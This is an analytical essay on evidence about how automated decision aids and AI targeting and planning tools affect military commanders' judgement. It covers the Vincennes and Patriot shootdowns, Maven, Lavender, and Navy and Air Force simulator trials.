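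The problems are a poor model of command. Their designers chose them because the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong, whereas an experienced fire officer's first idea is usually workable. The participants had no special expertise to give up, and each problem had one correct answer that a careful person could work out. The results are more relevant to tasks such as checking the fuel figures in a draft plan, where someone can accept a plausible wrong number that they would have caught by doing the sum.

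Shaw and Nave write about AI reshaping human reasoning, which suggests a lasting change, but their experiments compared people who had an assistant at the time with people who did not. Someone who copies a chatbot's wrong answer in the morning might solve a similar problem alone in the afternoon. For the same reason, none of these experiments can show whether using AI causes deskilling. To detect a loss of unaided skill, researchers have to test people without the machine, let them use it for weeks or months, and test them without it again, alongside a group who never had it.

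The aircraft experiments came closest to this, because participants answered in every round before any advice arrived. But the median cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, which is too short for a skill to fade, and the cadets had only just learned to recognise the aircraft. Over several years, an officer who resists bad advice in such a test could still lose the ability to plan without software, while one who follows the software too readily could keep that ability by regularly planning without it.

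## Investigations and reports of command systems used in combat

Experimenters can choose exactly what advice people receive, but they cannot reproduce the fear, noise and responsibility of combat. Investigators of real incidents study people who worked under those conditions. Because these investigators mostly study disasters, they can explain how a crew went wrong but not how often crews in the same position get it right.

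Investigations and reports of command systems used in combat draw on sources that deserve different weight. Official investigators can question witnesses and read a system's recordings, but they usually work for the institution whose reputation is at stake. Readers can check the record and interests of experts who speak under their own names. Unnamed officers may have seen the most, but outsiders cannot test what they say. The evidence on the shootdowns of 1988 and 2003 is mostly official findings and named testimony, while much of what the public knows about today's AI targeting systems comes from unnamed sources.

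### What Aegis displayed aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, with about 290 people on board. The official record does not support Kahn and colleagues' claim that the crew overrode a correct identification by the ship's Aegis system.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and the comments of two senior officers who reviewed them, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this was "still a matter for human judgment". The radar operators could not even tell an aircraft's size.

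Aegis measured Flight 655's position, course, speed and altitude, and recorded its replies to a radio signal that asks aircraft to identify themselves. Military aircraft can reply in forms called Mode II and Mode III, while airliners reply in Mode III. According to the ship's data tapes, Flight 655 sent only a Mode III code and climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it. An operator had labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast.

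The system therefore held accurate measurements that fitted an airliner, but it never identified the aircraft as one. Fogarty thought that a captain who had used only the system's data might not have fired. This is a weaker claim than the one in Kahn and colleagues' paper. The Vincennes is also a poor example of algorithm aversion, because the crew failed to use evidence on their consoles, and Aegis gave them no advice to reject.

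### How the crew came to see a fighter

The Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes when Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. US intelligence had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the same airfield.

About three minutes after take-off, the sailor responsible for identifying aircraft reported a Mode II reply with a code that Iranian F-14s used. He had read it on a separate indicator that received replies from one area at a time, and he had to re-aim it by hand as an aircraft moved. He had left it pointing near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the reply, because atmospheric conditions that day were carrying radio signals unusually far.

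Another crew member then attached the label "F-14" to the aircraft on the large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers. Those screens showed course, speed and labels but could not show altitude as it changed. The crew's guess thus appeared beside the radar's measurements, while the changing altitude, which most clearly contradicted it, was on smaller displays at individual consoles. One officer stood up and told Rogers that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

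Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but he waited because his ship had detected no radar signals from it. When it was about 15 miles away, the sailor who coordinated tactical information began to report that it was descending. He repeated this whenever the circuit was free because he feared the officers were forgetting the aircraft, and by the end he was shouting. His own console would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without looking at the console in front of him. He told the inquiry that he had no reason to doubt people he had worked with and found reliable.

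Rogers ordered the launch 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. He had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes and had spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear had thrown books and equipment around the combat centre.

Because the crew's memories differed so much from the tapes, Fogarty asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested that the coordinator had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. Fogarty accepted that stress, fixation on one task and such distortion may have played a major role. The two specialists arrived after the formal hearings had ended, and their explanation was an expert interpretation that nobody could test by rerunning the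 events.

There are simpler explanations for the false reports of a descent. Fogarty thought the coordinator could have confused altitude with range, which was falling. *The Vicennes incident*, a later analysis held by the Naval Postgraduate School, explores whether the computer's track numbers for the airliner and another aircraft were mixed up. The Vincennes had first tracked Flight 655 as 4474 and then as 4131. Two minutes before the launch, 4474 belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, so anyone who entered the old number would have read that aircraft's figures. If this happened, the fault lay partly in how the system handled track numbers, and less in the sailor's state of mind.

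Stress also affected what people remembered. An air control supervisor recalled seeing an altitude of 7,800 feet. The tapes show that the airliner passed through that height as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit it. Researchers who interview commanders about past incidents face the same problem with memory, usually without tapes to check it against.

### Whether better information would have changed the decision

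The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive. He believed the crew would have treated the aircraft much the same way if they had considered it unidentified instead of an F-14, because it had left a military airfield during a fight, was heading straight for the ship and had not answered warnings. He concluded that Rogers had no other prudent course.

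Crowe had a stake in the case he was judging. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts his first public account, that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor, with Fogarty's findings that it was climbing and inside the corridor. Crist gave the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure, but Crowe advised against it and the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn.

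The captain of the frigate Sides, 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft harmless. He recalled basing this on how far from his ship it would pass, what F-14s could do to ships, the lack of radar signals and past experience. Two of his crew thought it was a pilgrims' flight. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Rogers, because the aircraft was not flying towards the Sides, and the Sides was not fighting gunboats. But it shows that officers could read the available cues differently at the time, not only in hindsight.

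Some of the cues Rogers had learned from experience were poor. He had noticed that airliners kept close to the middle of their corridors, so an aircraft three or four miles off the centre line looked suspicious to him, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. He had been in the Gulf for about six weeks. In the month before the shootdown, US ships there made 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Crews could therefore learn what a challenged fighter looked like, but had almost no chance to learn how an airliner behaves when its pilot does not answer.

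Intuition about that situation therefore did not deserve much trust under Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Rogers's officers had trained together for months and held the required qualifications, except for one inexperienced officer in a key air-warfare post. Their training had included suicide aircraft, swarming boats and missile attacks. Fogarty recommended adding airliners that fly close to simulated enemy aircraft to the training. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*, the General Accounting Office complained in a report that operational tests lacked the kind of stress training that could prepare Aegis operators for combat.

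As a remedy, Fogarty and Crowe wanted the large screens to show altitude or whether an aircraft was climbing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci also said that Aegis operators would take psychological tests to ensure they were ready for combat. A climb indicator might have quickly corrected the crew's error. Psychological screening is based on the idea that some people withstand the pressure of combat better than others, which the inquiry had not examined.

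### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. An operator must authorise each launch in its semi-automatic mode, but in its automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, gives a first-hand account in *Patriot Wars* (2017) of how the Army came to rely on the automatic mode. That mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile. Patriot operates lower down, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous signals. The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode, but it seemed to work against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army began to rely on it.

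During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew was allowed to fire at such missiles in self-defence. Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

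This precaution failed in the second incident. Radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer overseeing several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only meant to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. When the interceptor switched on its own seeker, it detected a US Navy F/A-18.

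Three airmen died in the two incidents. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Hawley, who had read the board's reports, thought this was hindsight. He doubted the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had fired at an aircraft.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the campaign. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, so friendly fire accounted for 18 per cent of engagements. The figure is correct but depends on two events, and it measures how often a Patriot launch was a mistake, not how often Patriot misidentified a friendly aircraft as an enemy.

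The public summary of a classified report by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, gives totals of about 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy ballistic missiles. The two mistaken engagements amount to about one in 20,000 flights. Because real missiles are so rare, a system can be very accurate in classifying aircraft and still be wrong in nearly a fifth of its launches. An operator who understands this has good reason to question an alarm, even from software that is nearly always right.

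### Two diagnoses of the Patriot shootdowns

The Defense Science Board identified three weaknesses. First, the electronic system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Second, Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis ships did not reliably combine their data, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The third weakness was the way crews operated Patriot. The procedure was largely automatic, the crews had learned to trust the software, and the displays suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. The board added that there was often too little data to establish the exact cause of each incident.

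Hawley concentrated on the third problem and traced it to before the war. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but he found that developers had not fully fixed the fault and that crews' training had not covered it. He wrote, quoting the classified inquiry, that the Army's internal culture stressed "trusting the system without question". Training consisted of drills that crews could perform smoothly without learning to judge an unclear track. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts.

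Automation had turned these crews from controllers into monitors. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. People are bad at watching for rare events over long periods and, like Bainbridge's plant operators, need time to understand the situation before they can take over. Hawley concluded that a highly automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even with people at the controls. He also came to doubt that training could ever make people reliable at this kind of supervision, so he is more pessimistic than most advocates of keeping a human in control.

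Hawley's interpretation deserves weight because he developed it before the events of 2003. He wrote a paper on automation in air defence in 1992, and he recalls a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation telling him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. The paper was not published until 2005, so readers depend on Hawley's own recollection for the date of the warning. Hawley says researchers like him can predict the kinds of errors automation will cause but not when or how often they will occur.

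The two diagnoses would lead to different priorities. If faulty identification was the main cause, better transponders and data links would prevent most such shootdowns, even with the same crews. If crews were the main problem, better equipment would reduce false alarms, but crews would be no better at catching the rest and might be more inclined to believe them. The two explanations are compatible, and the board also recommended giving operators more control. Hawley reports that after the Army changed its procedures, similar errors still happened in tests of new software when events departed from the script. This suggests that the problem went beyond the hardware of 2003, though his report gives no figures.

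Most Patriot crews had probably never had the skill to lose, although the system is often used as an example in arguments about deskilling. According to Hawley, the Army cut training and reduced the experience of its crews after 1991, when the automatic mode seemed to have proved itself. Crews lacked expertise because leaders believed that more automation required less of it and chose to produce fewer experts, not because the software had taken over experts' work. Never-skilling can therefore result from a budget decision, and crews that practise only drills may look competent in every inspection. The Army later changed some of the training, although Hawley thought the changes fell well short.

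Distrust of Patriot after the accidents also created a risk. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled air defence in the war, barred Patriot units from firing without permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles leave too little time to ask for permission, so this in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles after that.

The errors on the Vincennes and in the Patriot units were nearly opposite. The ship's crew had accurate readings but believed a colleague instead, while the Patriot crews believed false readings from their system. Advice to trust machines more would have helped on the Vincennes but done harm in the Patriot units, and advice to trust them less would have had the opposite effect. In both cases, the people in charge needed to ask where their information had come from, but they did not have time and were not in the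 habit of asking.

### Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System has a much broader scope than Aegis or Patriot, because it can recommend targets across a whole theatre of war. The US military made it a formal programme in 2026.

The best-known claim about Maven's value comes from Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a CSET study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps adopted the system. The study reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven could do similar work to a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco is a named researcher who had access to the unit. But the corps developed its methods in exercises, while the larger cell worked in a war against an enemy who was trying to hide.

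The comparison measures how much work a staff can produce. It does not show whether the 20 people choose better or worse targets than the earlier cell of 2,000, or how well they would do if Maven went down. Most of the 2,000 were not making command decisions, so a smaller cell does not necessarily mean less judgement per target. However, some of them were learning how to assess targets.

Kane and Chaudhry's figure of roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran is a claim from press and research, not the finding of an inquiry. Planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war, and a target's place on a ranked list does not mean it was struck. The time available to review each target also depends on the number of reviewers. A cell of 20 working in two 12-hour shifts of ten would have 240 working hours a day, or about 14 minutes of one person's time for each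 of 1,000 targets. That could be enough to confirm a missile launcher that analysts had watched for months, but not to find out who is inside an unfamiliar building.

Demand for targets may also rise as a war goes on. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), an unnamed former senior military official said that after about two weeks a force begins to run through its prepared target list, and commanders start asking how fast staff can generate more. This would put the most pressure on reviewers just as the best-understood targets run out. The claim is plausible, and the official worked on deploying AI in combat, but it describes wars in general and includes no measurements of decisions.

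### Habsora and Lavender

Israel has used AI to produce large numbers of targets in Gaza. In 2023 the army publicised Habsora ("the Gospel"), a system that recommends sites to attack. That year Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine had since produced 100 in a day. Kochavi was in a position to know, but he also had reason to present the system as a success.

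The more serious allegations come from unnamed sources. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that they said had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

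The army denied this account. It said that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The Guardian then reported on a recorded talk from 2023 in which an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find members of armed groups. The talk makes it hard to accept the army's claim that it used no AI system to identify militants. It does not confirm the 20-second reviews or the error rate, and the only public evidence for those is still the testimony of the officers who described them.

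If the officers' account is accurate, their reviews could not catch most of the software's errors, because they confirmed only that a target was a man, and most people wrongly marked as militants would have been men. Spending longer on the same check would not have helped. An officer approving dozens of targets a day in this way would also get no practice in judging whether someone belonged to an armed group, and would seldom learn whether the software had been right.

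In December 2024, The Washington Post reported a dispute among senior Israeli commanders over the quality of the intelligence from AI systems, whether people examined the recommendations closely enough, and whether the emphasis on AI had weakened the army's intelligence capabilities. Its account relied largely on unnamed current and former soldiers and officials. Critics said that Unit 8200 had favoured engineers over Arabic specialists, and that junior analysts had found it harder to bring warnings directly to senior commanders. The army rejected criticism of its use of AI and said the tools made its work more accurate.

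This is the closest that reporting on current systems comes to claiming that expertise was lost. It mostly describes an organisation that changed whom it hired and listened to, rather than individual analysts who became worse at their jobs. It is also hard to separate from the argument over who was to blame for failing to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. People who had lost influence in the unit had reason to blame the technology, while the unit's leaders had reason to defend it. To test the claim, an outsider would need to compare analysts' assessments from before and after the change with what turned out to be true.

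### The missing measurements of commanders' judgement

Armed forces do not appear to be collecting such evidence. Defense One found little sign that the Pentagon was monitoring how its AI tools affect users, or acting to keep those users sharp. The same unnamed former official suggested that, given the speed of deployment, "maybe that hasn't been put in place". The French admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads military transformation at NATO, said that people who use AI more will use their brains differently, and that they need to be able to critique what it presents. Neither he nor the former official cited any measurements.

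The companies that supply the models may know even less about their effects on users. An official at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, told Defense One that the company's chief worry was that it had not validated its model for compiling target lists. The company learned only afterwards that planners had used its tools for the US raid into Venezuela in January 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, worried instead that users might come to depend too much on a single tool they could not trust.

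Two academic papers covered by Defense One suggest what monitoring should look for. A Princeton paper found that ordinary conversations with a popular chatbot raised people's confidence without bringing them closer to the truth, much as confirming evidence would. In the combat centre of the Vincennes, colleagues reinforced one another's belief that the aircraft was an F-14, and an agreeable chatbot could have the same effect on a staff. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who co-wrote the other paper, expects language models to discourage experienced analysts from using the intuitive strategies that help them spot rare exceptions. The researchers did not test this prediction on military analysts.

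No published study appears to have measured whether commanders who use Maven keep, lose or gain unaided skill. The official investigations by Fogarty and the Army's board examined whether crews had enough expertise at the time of each incident, but nobody had measured the same people's skill before and after years of using the system. The Patriot cases offer the closest evidence, because Hawley could describe how training had changed over two decades, but he had no test results.

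The records of the Vincennes are unusually complete, and investigators could reconstruct which aircraft many of the operators had selected on their consoles, and when. They could not extract the same data from the consoles of the captain, his air-warfare adviser or the tactical action officer, so they depended largely on testimony for those three. Modern targeting software could log every click by every user. But unless commanders also record their own view before they see a recommendation, the logs will show only what they approved, not what they would have decided alone.

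## Trials of decision aids in simulators and exercises

A simulator lets researchers give several crews the same emergency, with and without a decision aid, and compare how they do. Armed forces have tested two different kinds of aid. In the 1990s the US Navy built displays that helped officers see what kind of situation they faced. Since 2025 the US Air Force has been testing software that drafts plans for people to choose from.

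### Displays that support recognition

The US Navy set up its TADMUS programme after the Vincennes shot down an airliner. Researchers first tested experienced officers in a simulated combat centre with the displays then in service, and found that they sometimes lost track of the situation. The officers mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and linked the ship's own actions to the wrong aircraft. Some kept their first opinion of an aircraft whatever they learned later.

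*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the prototype that the Navy built to reduce such errors. It was meant for the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the fight for the captain. These officers mostly judged aircraft by recognition, so the designers wanted the software to support recognition and leave as much of the deciding as possible to the officers. They chose not to filter the ship's data or process it heavily, and showed numbers as pictures where they could.

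One panel showed a side view of a selected aircraft, with its height and distance, the path it had flown, and the ranges at which it could hit the ship or the ship could hit it. An arrow beside the altitude showed whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, which the large screens on the Vincennes had not shown. Another panel showed the ship's planned responses on a timeline and marked the ones the crew had completed. A row of buttons listed the most urgent aircraft first and changed order as the situation developed, so that a captain absorbed in one contact would notice another.

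For unclear cases, another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, the missing facts and the assumptions behind it. To treat an aircraft as a threat, for example, the captain might have to assume that it carried a weapon. Seeing that assumption in writing could prompt the captain to send a friendly aircraft to check.

The software still ranked the aircraft and assessed how threatening each one was, and officers who tried it asked for a way to override the rankings and assessments. They also disliked a panel of coloured squares that showed how closely an aircraft fitted the template of a known threat, and the designers removed the panel.

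### Tests with eight Navy teams

Eight expert teams each worked through four scenarios, two with the prototype beside their usual displays and two without it. The researchers varied the order. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions near a coast, in which the teams had to deal with many aircraft and ships in a short time, several of them with unclear intentions.

The researchers asked each team at set moments which contacts mattered most, and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the prototype named significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. There was no difference late in the scenario, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious by then. Teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They talked less, since they could read speeds and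 heights themselves, and rated the system's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 on average.

These are good results for officers who had only just learned to use the system, but the trial was small and the people who tested the prototype had also helped to design it. The trial could not show which panels accounted for the results, and it gives little evidence about the error that led to the programme, firing on a harmless aircraft. Officers thought the list of evidence would help to prevent such mistakes, but that was only their opinion. A crew that recognises real threats sooner might also see threats that are not there, and the scores for defensive action would not show this.

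Morrison and colleagues thought less experienced officers might gain more from the tool than experts, who already coped well with the old displays. If so, beginners could either learn from the tool or rely on it instead of thinking for themselves, depending on the training that came with it.

### Training with the same display

In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith describe a course for officers at the Navy's surface warfare school. Using all the training methods from the TADMUS programme would have taken about twelve and a half hours, so the researchers chose the most effective ones and cut the total to five and a half. Students took a computer-based course on decision-making and a half-hour workshop on teamwork, then practised as a team in a simulator.

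After each practice scenario, the team received a summary of how it had handled three critical events. An instructor then replayed the scenario on the new display and paused it at the difficult moments. In the Persian Gulf, for example, the rules required a crew to check that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it, but by then the aircraft could be close enough to fire. Inexperienced students often mishandled this, and during the pause they could agree on what to do next time. The student captain led the discussion after the second scenario.

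This use of the display gave officers the prompt, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition. A captain at sea seldom gets such feedback, but in a scenario the instructor knows the true identity of every aircraft. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe a self-paced version that crews could use aboard ship.

Johnston and colleagues planned to compare eight six-person teams that had both the display and the training with eight teams that had neither. Even clearly better results from the first group would have been hard to interpret, because those teams would spend two days on the experiment and the others one. Five earlier teams had used the display without the training, but mainly to refine the procedure. The trained teams would also have the display in every final test, so the experiment could not show what they had learned to do without it.

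### Software that drafts the plans

The Air Force calls its experiments DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Programmers from several companies, and a team from the Air Force, have two weeks to write software for one part of the work of battle managers, who assign aircraft and weapons to targets. The programmers often sit beside the battle managers and change the code in response to their complaints. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes a model in which the Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, so that it can test and buy software for each.

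The Air Force claimed that in the first round of its experiments, in June 2025, AI made decisions seven times faster without making more mistakes. The task in the second round, in July, was to choose the best available weapon for a target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that machines answered in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No battle manager could read them all, so the software's ranking largely determined which ones people considered.

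Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that runs the experiments, was more guarded. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that people had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software ten in about eight seconds, but that some of the software's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives another example, in which software proposed infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. Claude said that two weeks was too short to build in every check. The Department of War estimated that a single correction would have raised one company's share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

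Claude's remarks are consistent with the claim that the software was as accurate as people, because people's plans also contain errors, though the errors may differ. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that when he needed to investigate something he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He valued software that suggested options he would have missed. He also said that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment, so the suggestions that helped him most were the ones he was least able to check.

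### The DASH 3 comparison

In the third round, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel had to draft complete courses of action. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, that people typically took around 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. AI systems took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's options were viable.

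Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The 97 per cent is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent is typical human performance. Picking the best tool after the event overstates its performance, because even among equally good tools the luckiest will score above the average.

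The organisers had also deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship or investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables of missile performance, and the human participants forgot or misremembered parts of them under pressure. The company that made the best tool had reformatted all the spreadsheets and rewritten the narrative passages so that its program could read them. In combat, somebody would have to do this work while the facts were changing.

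Weather contributed to some of the known errors in July. The simulation could not fully include weather, so in September human organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield. The high score therefore does not show that the developers had fixed the earlier problem. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

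Despite these reservations, the result is important because commanders face unfamiliar problems with too much to read and too little time. In those conditions, a program that stores every missile's range has an advantage over a tired officer. The comparison tests that advantage fairly, but it is a poor test of whether software plans better than experienced staff working on problems they know.

Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist who works on the experiments, predicted in the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools* that human-machine teams would outperform either partner alone. In the studies pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, such teams on average did worse than the better partner alone. To test Frost's prediction, the Air Force would need to publish how often battle managers chose sound plans after seeing the software's options.

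### One bad plan in ten

Suppose a tool's plans are viable 97 per cent of the time and it offers a commander ten. If errors are independent across plans, the chance that all ten are viable is 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 74 per cent. In about 26 per cent of cases, the commander would receive at least one unviable plan, and somebody in the headquarters would have to be able to spot it.

Errors in the ten plans are probably not independent. A program that has misread the range of a missile will repeat the mistake in every plan that uses the missile. In the extreme case, all ten plans would be bad 3 per cent of the time and sound otherwise. Fewer sets would then contain bad plans, but those plans would be harder to notice because the commander would have no sound plan to compare them with.

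On the DASH 3 figures, an officer who cannot tell good plans from bad should accept the best tool's plan. Doing so becomes dangerous when conditions differ from those of the test, because the officer may not know that the weather, a mislabelled spreadsheet or an enemy deception has invalidated the 97 per cent figure, and will go on trusting the tool.

Checking a plan may be easier than writing one. A battle manager could notice an infrared weapon assigned to a cloudy target without having thought of the right weapon. But people who forgot the missile tables while planning would have the same trouble when checking. Checking ten plans at two minutes each would also take 20 minutes, slightly more than the 19 that people took to plan without help. To keep the gain in speed, an officer would have to check fewer plans or read them less carefully.

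### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force linked several tools in an experiment described in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. One program recommended what to do about a target, another ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and a third added the supporting aircraft and equipment. Different companies had written the programs, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed the results between them. Linking tools this way can compound their errors. If each of the three steps were right 97 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the final result would be right about 91 per cent of the time.

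Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that with the software it could do five or six in that time. During that week, the team was also learning the scenario and the developers were changing the software to suit it. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that analysis of the data was continuing, but that early trends resembled those of the previous rounds.

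The Air Force announced the results of another round in September 2026. A member of the Space Force led the crew, the rules of engagement changed during the scenario, and software let participants compare their performance with and without the tools. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes Ohlund as saying that the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. It gives no figures for speed or viability. Such problems are closer to what commanders face, but they are harder to score, because a percentage of viable plans means little unless the judges agree on which plans are viable.

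### Language models in Army exercises

The Army's recent evidence is less systematic and mostly about language models. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) draw on two exercises in July 2025 and call this evidence anecdotal. They open with a story about a lieutenant colonel who has 60 seconds to decide whether to fire on a drone swarm that an AI system has identified with 98.7 per cent confidence. They say the story is fiction, so it is not evidence of how officers behave.

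In one game at the US Army War College, a team of staff officers had access to Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at first, but the officers turned to it as soon as they had permission. It suggested a plan that looked sound but ignored limits on resources, which the team realised thirty minutes into play. One member still defended the plan, saying "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think that the suggestion had anchored the team, meaning that a first idea kept influencing their later thinking, and that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

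The incident resembles automation bias, since the officer deferred to the machine after the team had found the error. But no comparison team received the same plan from a human adviser, and staffs also cling to plans that people have written, particularly once they have begun to carry them out.

In the other exercise, Army strategists in training had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. They never mentioned Taiwan, and it never came up in the software's output. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent. The example is too weak to support that claim, because tension over Taiwan has many precedents in a model's training data and one omission by a 2024 model cannot show what models are unable to do. It does show that software may miss what its users miss, which undermines Hoffman's hope that it would warn commanders of overlooked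 risks. The students did not simply follow the software, because their final proposal was much less aggressive than its first recommendation.

Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) describes an April 2026 exercise in Louisiana in which each staff section of a 101st Airborne Division brigade had its own language model, trained on military doctrine. The commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, did not use the models to draft courses of action because he thought they handled three-dimensional space poorly. The staff instead used them to analyse the mission, write orders and process more than 25,000 reports in ten days.

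Bell said his brigade could send its first warning order in under half an hour, and that battalions had their orders 72 hours ahead of time. The battalions used the extra days to rehearse and build more obstacles, and the staff spent more time on war games. This is one of the few reports of a headquarters using saved time for harder thinking, as optimists about AI expect, but it is one commander's account of his own unit's success, with no comparison brigade. Bell's doubts about planning do not necessarily conflict with the DASH results, since the Air Force's tools were custom-built for well-defined problems, while his brigade had to fight over real ground.

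An essay for the Modern War Institute describes another brigade staff that did the planning itself and used AI to draft the order. The lead planner stood at a map and talked through a defence for 20 minutes while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order. The officers still had to work out the plan and explain it aloud to colleagues who could object, which is the part of the work that most resembles practice in judgement.

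### Performance after the trial

The trials measured how fast people worked, how good their plans or actions were and how much they liked or trusted the aid. Trust is the hardest of these to interpret, because growing trust is an improvement only if the tool is trustworthy. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, said she began as a sceptic and came to trust the tools, although she described some of their output as "about 80% solutions". A participant who has watched a tool succeed for two weeks in a simulation has little basis for judging when it will fail.

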